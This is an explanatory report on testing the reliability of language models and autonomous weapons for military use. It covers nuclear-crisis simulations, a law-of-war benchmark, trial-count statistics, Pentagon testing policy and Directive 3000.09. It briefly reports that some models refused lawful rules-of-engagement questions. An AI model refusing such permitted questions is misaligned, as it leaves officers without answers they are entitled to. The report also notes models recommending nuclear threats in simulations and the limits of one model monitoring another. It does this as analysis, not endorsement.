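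How often the answers matched depended on the subject. All five answers matched on about two-thirds of the prompts about arms control and about stopping another state's nuclear programme. They matched on 99% of the prompts about whether a country should build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no.

The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, a sensible precaution because language models can favour the option in a particular position. The five prompts were therefore not quite identical, and the disagreement between runs reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to the order. The order probably contributed little in the crisis scenarios, where models chose each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position made no difference.

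The most consistent model was not always the most restrained. Gemini's answers varied least in the crisis simulations, and it chose "no escalation" more often than any other model. But it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude never chose to use them. GLM and DeepSeek were the least consistent and chose nuclear threats most often, in 22% and 20% of their answers. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78% came from prompts that it answered differently on another run.

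Two models that recommend a nuclear threat equally often can pose different problems. Suppose both do so in 20% of answers, but the first recommends a threat every time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, while the second recommends one in a fifth of runs of every scenario. Experts can examine the scenarios in which the first model recommends a threat and judge whether it makes sense there. The second model gives them no such pattern to examine, and a commander who receives a single answer recommending a threat cannot tell that four out of five runs would not have recommended one.

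The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

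Adding sentences had smaller effects. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Because these sentences add information, the result is weak evidence of how models respond to rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

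Language models can be much more consistent on other tasks. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models to predict how individuals would answer survey questions. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had alphas of 0.97 to 0.98 on two questions, while GPT-5.4-mini had 0.60 and 0.77. These results don't show that newer models are consistent enough for military advice, because the temperature was only 0.2 and predicting a survey answer is simpler than managing a nuclear crisis. But the models differed even at the same temperature, so a force would have to measure each one's consistency separately.

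### Knowing the rules of war

None of these studies can show whether the advice was correct, because a nuclear crisis has no established right answers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 519 multiple-choice questions that do have right answers. The researchers wrote them, with help from language models, from the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulation. People checked each question against the source text.

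Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. A few also refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety training, and a refusal would fail an officer who needs to know what the rules allow.

A high score is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the advantage. A model can know this rule and still misjudge whether 15 deaths are excessive in a particular case, which is what a commander has to decide.

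Johns and colleagues report accuracy and refusals, but not whether answers changed between runs. A model that scores 95% gets about 26 of the 519 questions wrong, but they may be the same questions every time or different ones. If they are the same, lawyers can identify the rules the model misunderstands and warn its users. If they vary, an error could occur on any topic, but asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove many of the errors.

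### A game is not a staff process

In the simulations by Rivera, Drinkall and Payne, the model plays a national leader and its choice takes effect at once, so a strange choice on the third day affects the rest of the game. On a military staff, officers review a model's draft and can reject it, as the brigade at Fort Polk did with the invented control measures. They might also discard an absurd course of action before a commander saw it.

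In real use, wording and data also vary in ways the games leave out, and staff officers can ask follow-up questions, which a multiple-choice test does not allow. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options on a sample of prompts, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. The researchers say that a model set up with its own instructions, documents and tools needs separate testing. The 43% figure therefore does not show how often a planning tool at a particular headquarters will give the same advice when asked again.

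### Human advisers disagree too

The objection that language models give varying advice would be weaker if human advice varied just as much. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) offer the best available comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave the Taiwan Strait game that Shrivastava later adapted to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts playing it. Players first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. The researchers designed the game to have no best choice.

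They compared how often human and simulated teams chose each of 21 possible actions, and found no statistically significant difference on 16 of them for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the rest, the models differed from the experts and from one another. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

These frequencies also indicate how much the players disagreed. If a share $p$ of teams chooses an action, the probability that two randomly chosen teams differ on it is

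$$2p(1-p)$$

If 60% of teams choose to hold fire, two teams picked at random will differ on this 48% of the time. The same calculation applies to simulated teams, so where a model chooses an option about as often as the human teams do, its runs disagree about as often as teams of experts do. The evidence for a match is limited, because a test with only 48 human teams could miss a moderate difference. But it suggests that, on roughly half of the decisions in this game, the models' choices varied no more between runs than the experts' choices did between teams.

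However, this comparison matches each run of one model with a different human team, and 48 teams are likely to disagree. A fairer test would put the same crisis to the same team twice, but people would remember their first answer. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that a useful comparison would need a large and varied group.

Human disagreement is also easier for a commander to use. If the intelligence officer wants to wait and the operations officer wants to attack, the commander hears both, can ask each for reasons, and may know from experience which one tends to be cautious. A planning tool normally shows one answer, so the commander doesn't see the plan it would have written on the next run unless somebody asks again.

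Asking the model to stage a debate does not solve this. When Lamparth and colleagues had the models write out a team's discussion, the players agreed in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. A staff that wants to see the range of a model's advice would probably learn more from several separate runs than from one simulated debate.

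## Testing frontier models for the Pentagon: how much evidence a test can give

Twenty runs of one prompt can show that a model's advice varies, but it takes far more runs to show that a model seldom fails. The US military now wants to put new models into service within weeks of their release. Policy and staffing affect how much testers can learn in that time, but no policy can change how much evidence a given number of runs provides.

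### The thirty-day target

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market. Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Through its GenAI.mil project, it plans to give such models to three million military and civilian staff.

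Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Congress requires some testing of major weapons by law, but most of the detailed procedures for AI are in the department's own manuals, so the board could waive many of them.

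In June, President Trump added a directive for all national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Agencies must make frontier models available "without delay", but they must also test them rigorously and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for review. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

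Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model does what people intend). Models improve quickly, so a long test keeps troops on a worse one in the meantime. Suppose a staff makes 1,000 requests a day, and its present model gets one in 20 wrong while a new model would get one in 50 wrong. A three-month test would then mean about 2,700 extra errors. This argument is strong when a new model replaces an older one in the same job, but much weaker when the job is new to AI, because a trained officer would otherwise do it.

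The department also expects to learn more from use than from tests. Hegseth wants operators to try new tools in the field and report back within days. Stanley (2026), testifying to Congress for the AI office in May, said that after the campaign in Iran the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. Operators can learn from a campaign that a tool is useful, but they cannot know how often it was wrong unless somebody counted the errors.

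Some critics support removing the old rules. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of barriers necessary and overdue, but argue that the department has not built up its capacity to evaluate models at the same pace. In May it went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also think hurried testing could slow adoption, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

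Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to assurance. They are mostly right, although the memorandum does assign the task of writing test methods. They also attribute the 30-day deadline to the memorandum, but it comes from Hegseth's strategy. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, as evidence that models are unreliable. The models tested gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of its short factual questions. Vendors have since replaced those models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, and the department's own test results go out of date in the same way.

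### What the test guidance asks for

The most detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's manual for operational testing, mentioned earlier (*DoD Manual 5000.101*, 2024). Operational testing checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions, so it is a form of validation.

The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers withhold the fourth from the developers. It must not overlap with the other three and must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. A developer who had seen these cases could build a model that passed them and failed on everything else.

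Testers also have to assess how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. The test plan must describe how the force will monitor the system in service and which changes will require new tests. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

These demands are sensible, but the manual excludes generative AI, including the language models at the centre of the January strategy. It also excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and so probably the X-62A's dogfighting agents.

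Applying the manual to a commercial language model would be difficult anyway. Testers are supposed to get the trained model and its training data, which vendors usually keep secret. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent told the Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004) that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. A model trained on much of the public internet may also have been trained on the test cases. Testers who can't inspect the training data have to write new cases or use classified ones that the vendor has never had.

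Britain's rules concentrate more on who is responsible. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for their AI. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British military safety practice also relies on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases suit a model whose outputs vary quite well, because the team has to state what it is claiming before anyone can decide how much testing the claim needs. The American manual gives testers more guidance on which data to collect. Neither the manual nor JSP 936 sets a number of trials for every system, so someone still has to work that out.

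### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a planning assistant fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and that one trial's result does not affect the next. The chance of completing $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find out how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a clean test, statisticians look for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

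$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If they see one or two failures, they need more trials.

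| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The last two columns apply only if nobody changes the model after a failure. If engineers fix the fault, they have a different model and the count starts again.

Whether one failure in 1,000 is good enough depends on the use. If three million people each asked one question a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a day, most of them harmless errors in emails and summaries. In a tool that nominated 1,000 targets a day, the same rate would produce about one wrong target a day.

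Testers also have to define failures that a grader can recognise, such as a military unit that the model invented or a travel time that is off by an hour. "Bad advice in a nuclear crisis" does not work as a definition, because experts disagree about what good advice would be. A test that finds no such failures shows that certain recognisable errors are rare and that the model is more predictable in that respect, but not that the rest of its advice is right.

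If an officer needs ten minutes to grade a plan, grading 3,000 plans takes 500 hours. Three officers working full-time could do that in 30 days, which would cover one model on one task. To test models from eight vendors on ten tasks in the same time, the department would need 240 officers, and to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 it would need 2,400.

Software can do much of the grading, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as they can. An automatic grader that misses half the failures doubles the number of clean trials required, from 3,000 to 6,000. The greater danger is a grader that misses one kind of failure every time, since no number of extra trials would reveal that failure.

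### Why repeated runs count for less

Writing a realistic scenario takes an expert hours or days, but rerunning it takes seconds. So testers will be tempted to write 300 scenarios, run each one ten times and report 3,000 trials.

Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent trials. If the model misreads a map in one run, it will probably misread the same map in others. Statisticians measure this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if a scenario always gives the same result. When failures are rare, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that a scenario which failed once will fail again on the next run. With $k$ scenarios and $m$ runs of each, the usual correction gives the number of independent trials that the test is worth:

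$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 300 scenarios, ten runs each and an assumed correlation of 0.5, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3{,}000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 545$$

A clean result would rule out a failure rate of about one in 180, not one in 1,000. More runs hardly help.

| Runs of each of 300 scenarios | Total runs | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
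|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.60% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 30,000 | 594 | 0.51% |

By this formula, repeating 300 scenarios any number of times gives no more evidence than 600 trials. Suppose, for example, that the model fails half its runs of a few "bad" scenarios and never fails in the others. Ten runs would expose a bad scenario 99.9% of the time, so extra runs add almost nothing. After a test with no failures, the testers know only that fewer than about 1% of scenarios are bad, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%. They could lower that upper limit only by testing more scenarios.

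The formula gives a cautious estimate for a test with no failures. With some other patterns of failure, the 3,000 runs would be equivalent to more than 545 trials, but never to more than 3,000.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In the nuclear-crisis tests by Jensen and colleagues, agreement between a model's runs, measured on a similar scale, ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini. If pass-or-fail results were as strongly correlated, 3,000 runs on 300 scenarios would give as much evidence as about 580 independent trials for DeepSeek and 370 for Gemini. The more consistent a model is, the less testers learn by running the same scenario again. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, the correlation is 1, so the nine extra runs of each scenario add no evidence.

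Testing minor variations of a scenario has the same weakness. The thousands of prompts in the same study were variations on only 151 scenarios, which was a good way to study how the advice varied. But if answers to different versions of one scenario also had a correlation of 0.5, the roughly 47,600 answers from each model might be worth only about 300 independent trials as evidence about a failure rate.

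Running the same scenario repeatedly is still useful for measuring how often a fault occurs in that situation, but testers need a varied set of scenarios to learn how the model behaves more broadly.

### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even one failure in 10,000 would be far too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined such systems, including the flight controls of an airliner. For this software, the rule of three gives the three billion failure-free hours mentioned earlier, which ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years to complete.

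Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to record how quickly failures become rarer as engineers remove faults, then extend the trend to a very low failure rate. They found that this too takes an impractical amount of testing.

The second is redundancy. If two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both programs should fail together once in 100 million uses. In experiments, however, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some inputs are hard for everybody. Engineers could find out how often two programs fail together only by testing the pair, which takes as many trials as they had hoped to avoid.

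This second argument also applies to the popular idea of having one language model check another. Suppose the first model gets one answer in 100 wrong and the checker misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, one answer in 10,000 is wrong and gets through. But vendors train their models on much the same text, so the checker may miss the errors that the first model tends to make. If it misses half of them, one answer in 200 is wrong and gets through. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when several stations showed the same nonexistent missile.

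A program that drafts emails does not need a record of a billion hours without failure, but testing alone could never establish the reliability that people would want from a model that helps to identify an incoming missile. Engineers must either rely on something other than that model's test record, such as a simple monitor that they can verify, or keep the model out of the decision.

### When war differs from the test

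The rule of three assumes that testers draw their scenarios from the same mixture of situations that the model will meet in service. If a share $w$ of wartime cases is of a kind that the test left out, the failure rate in war is

$$p_{\text{war}} = (1-w)\,p_{\text{test}} + w\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose testers have shown that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, but a fifth of the cases in a war are unlike those tested, and the model fails on 5% of these new cases. The overall failure rate is then about 1%, ten times the limit the testers thought they had established, and more trials of the original kind would not have revealed the problem.

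To address this, the manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble the operational environment, and it requires independent test data to include unfamiliar cases. This works for foreseeable differences, such as snow or a new camera, but an enemy who studies the system is harder to represent. If an opponent discovers a paint pattern that makes a recogniser mistake a military vehicle for a civilian bus, every vehicle in the next attack may carry it. The failure rate on those vehicles could be close to 100%, whatever it was on the test range.

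The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in its recommendations on testing (CNAS 2025) that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. For example, a summary could get every fact right and still be useless to a commander who has 30 seconds to read it.

The department's argument for learning in the field is strong here, because actual use supplies thousands of real cases. But an error adds to the evidence only if someone notices and records it, and a user who receives a plausible but false summary may never find out. Field experience can therefore supplement testing only where the force monitors outputs and checks a sample of them against the truth.

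### When the model changes

A test result describes one configuration. When the vendor releases a new version, the old result is still useful background, since a new model often resembles its predecessor, but the statistical bound does not apply to the new version. To apply it, testers would have to assume that the update did not raise the failure rate, which is what they want to find out.

A team can check for large changes fairly easily. If it reruns the 20 to 50 test cases that Levinson recommends and all of them pass, the failure rate on cases like these is probably below 14% (with 20 cases) or 6% (with 50). This is a good way to discover that an update has broken something badly, but it would usually miss a rise from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100.

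Small changes in the failure rate take many trials to detect. Testers would need about 18,500 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a new model arrived every two months, they would hardly finish one comparison before starting the next.

One option is to update less often. A force could put each new model into low-risk work within 30 days and keep an older, better-tested one for targeting or planning. But in his memorandum, Hegseth calls for rapid updates at every level and says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". Another option is to test less after a small update, but customers usually cannot tell how much a vendor has changed the model.

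NSPM-11 would help with one part of this. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement is meant to stop vendors from restricting or disabling their products. Testers could also use it to learn when their evidence was out of date, though they would still need time to gather new evidence.

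### Who is left to do the testing

In October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the department oversees its AI. AI office officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The AI office's Responsible AI Division assesses, tests and monitors AI systems, among other duties. By February it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

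GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one use of AI each. The uses included target recognition and AI agents.

| Question about the selected use | Yes | No or not known |
|---|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | 6 | 4 |
| Would someone continuously monitor the outputs in service? | 7 | 3 |
| Did any requirements match the department's principles for responsible AI? | 6 | 4 |

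GAO acknowledges that ten cases cannot represent 378 or more, and respondents answered in the summer of 2025, before the new strategy. The second row still matters to the case for speed, because if the department is to learn from use instead of from long tests, it has to monitor outputs, and three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent also said the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

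The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has lost many more people. Congress created it in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work, and it issued the manual on testing AI. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within a week. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

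The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery, to 45 posts by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some of the 92 programmes removed had finished testing or merged with others, and the department had cancelled some.

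The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database. They thought the cuts had made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO described this as a risk and did not identify any weapon to which it had happened.

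The effect on frontier models is harder to judge. The office oversees weapons programmes, so it would probably never have overseen a chatbot subscription. Its role matters more once a model becomes part of a weapon or a command system. The services often buy such technology through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, where the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in February 2026. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with policy and emerging technologies, although extending the manual to generative AI would be that kind of work.

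In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the department's test policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. The department agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. It had acted on none of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also protested that the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). For four decades, those reports had been the main way people outside the government learned how many trials a weapon had undergone and how many it had failed.

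## Rules that require human judgment over weapons

The diminished test office also has a role under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, but it requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when troops use force, and senior officials must approve some weapons before anyone develops or fields them.

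### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship an officer has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous. A weapon that runs on handwritten rules and one that runs on a neural network belong to the same category if the operator's role is the same.

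The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The US government explained in 2018 that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The directive also does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, then let it choose targets within those limits. This works only if the commander can predict what the weapon will do in those conditions.

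The directive therefore requires testers to show that a weapon functions "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. A run-time monitor could enforce the time and area limits, but not the choice of target. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must recheck that it works as intended. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and does not require repeatable output.

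Three officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in case of "urgent military need", and ordinary semi-autonomous weapons do not need a review. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to decision-support software that picks a building for a pilot to bomb.

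### The directive in 2026

No revision or waiver of the directive has become public in 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 version as current policy. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update. The lack of a public waiver is only weak evidence that none has been granted, because the department must report waivers to Congress but not to the public. The directive is policy and not law, so the Barrier Removal Board created by the January AI strategy could in principle set parts of it aside.

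Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command has not changed the directive, but it may add to pressure for waivers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons and vehicles. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Under the current directive, the command's autonomous weapons will need the same approvals as anyone else's.

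### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

Under the directive, the department judges whether its own weapons are reliable enough. In early 2026 this led to a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied it with Claude models. The company's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted the restriction removed.

In a public statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability. On the same day Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and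 would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. Anthropic sued the government in March.

Parnell and Amodei disagreed about who should decide, but their statements hardly conflict on reliability. Parnell did not claim that the models were good enough for such weapons, and Amodei gave no failure rate to show that they were not.

Anthropic knows how it trained the model, which government testers usually cannot find out. But a weapon's reliability also depends on its sensors, any monitor that confines it and where troops use it, and the department knows far more about those. The department also answers to an elected president and Congress. If vendors had a veto, each could set its own threshold, and troops might lose a tool because a company changed its mind.

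The weakness in the department's position is that "lawful" is not a standard of reliability. The reliability requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the department that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required, so loosening that requirement would also loosen the limit on the models.

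### The Senate's draft

Congress could make the requirement harder to change by putting it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Its draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what that means in practice. Operators must be able to supervise a system, see adequate monitoring data, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The draft would also write the senior review into law and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

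Another provision would require systems to keep records of their target selection "data and logic". The data are easy to save. In a Patriot, the logic is a set of written rules, but the closest equivalent in a neural network is the exact weights and software, which would let engineers rerun a case but not necessarily explain it. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the error counts that field experience normally lacks. The committee assigns the testing to the operational test office, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

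The draft the committee approved becomes law only if both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, and the final wording may differ. The draft also called for a robotics and autonomous systems command. On 30 November the officials planning one were still preparing for the possibility that Congress would not legislate, which suggests that the act had not yet passed.

### Five seconds to decide

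Neither the directive nor the committee's list sets a minimum time for a person to think. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that need to respond faster would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they keep learning more until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friend from foe. Driving is an imperfect comparison because a driver can look up and see whether there is a lorry ahead, while an operator cannot tell whether a symbol on a screen is right by looking at it.

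The Patriot shootdowns that ARI cites as evidence undermine its proposed five-second minimum. ARI writes that the crews had ten seconds or less and that human control was meaningless at that speed, so five seconds would also be too short. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. If so, they had twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired, because nothing on their screen contradicted the computer. The rule would probably exempt a Patriot as a time-critical defensive system.

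The rule would guarantee a pause in which somebody could stop the attack, except where a waiver or exemption applied. It would also make commanders justify removing people from the decision, rather than keeping them in it. But the operator might still lack the means or the attention to check the target. An operator could approve 720 engagements an hour, one after another, and still comply with the rule. ARI itself calls the delay a precondition for meaningful oversight, not a guarantee of it.

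Another ARI proposal might help the operator's judgment more. Before the department signed a contract, the vendor would have to supply a document listing the gaps in the model's training data, the conditions in which developers had validated it, its known failures and the uses it was unfit for. An operator who knew that a recogniser's training data included no images of snow would have a reason to doubt its results in snow.

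### Reviewing a weapon that is right most of the time

Lawyers are supposed to review a new weapon long before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Among other things, reviewers ask whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires.

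A weapon that recognises its own targets identifies them only with some probability, and the law does not specify what probability is acceptable. The probability that an attack hits civilians also depends on where troops use the weapon. Suppose that an armed drone recognises 90% of military trucks, mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for military trucks, and attacks everything it classifies as a military truck. The table shows the average results in two places.

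| Place | Military trucks present | Civilian vehicles present | Military trucks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert supply route | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Edge of a town | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 36% |

The drone is equally accurate in both places, but at the edge of the town more than a third of its attacks hit civilians. A reviewer could approve it for the desert and prohibit it near towns. According to a UN transcript of talks on autonomous weapons, Mexico's delegate similarly argued that reviews are needed to identify in advance the conditions that make a weapon's use lawful.

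Such a decision depends on the accuracy of the 0.5% figure. To show that the error rate is no higher, testers would need about 600 independent trials without an error. They would have to repeat the trials for each environment that might affect recognition and after each update to the recogniser.

### Shells and bombs also scatter

One reply is that no weapon is certain to hit its target. Shells and bombs miss, often by a long way, and lawyers still approve them. The law does not require certainty from a gunner, so it would be odd to require it from software.

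Engineers describe a weapon's scatter by its circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, the probability that a round lands within a distance $r$ is

$$P(r) = 1 - 2^{-(r/\text{CEP})^2}$$

With a CEP of 50 metres, half the bombs land within 50 metres of the aim point, 94% within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150 metres. A commander who knows that a hospital stands 150 metres from the aim point can work out before the attack that a bomb has about a 0.2% chance of landing at least that far away in any direction. The commander can then allow for the blast, move the aim point or call off the attack.

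These figures come from test firings, and they remain valid for targets that nobody has fired at before. Scatter has physical causes, such as wind and small differences between rounds, so it does not depend on whether the target is a tank or an ambulance. Range and weather alter it, but gunners have measured and tabulated those effects.

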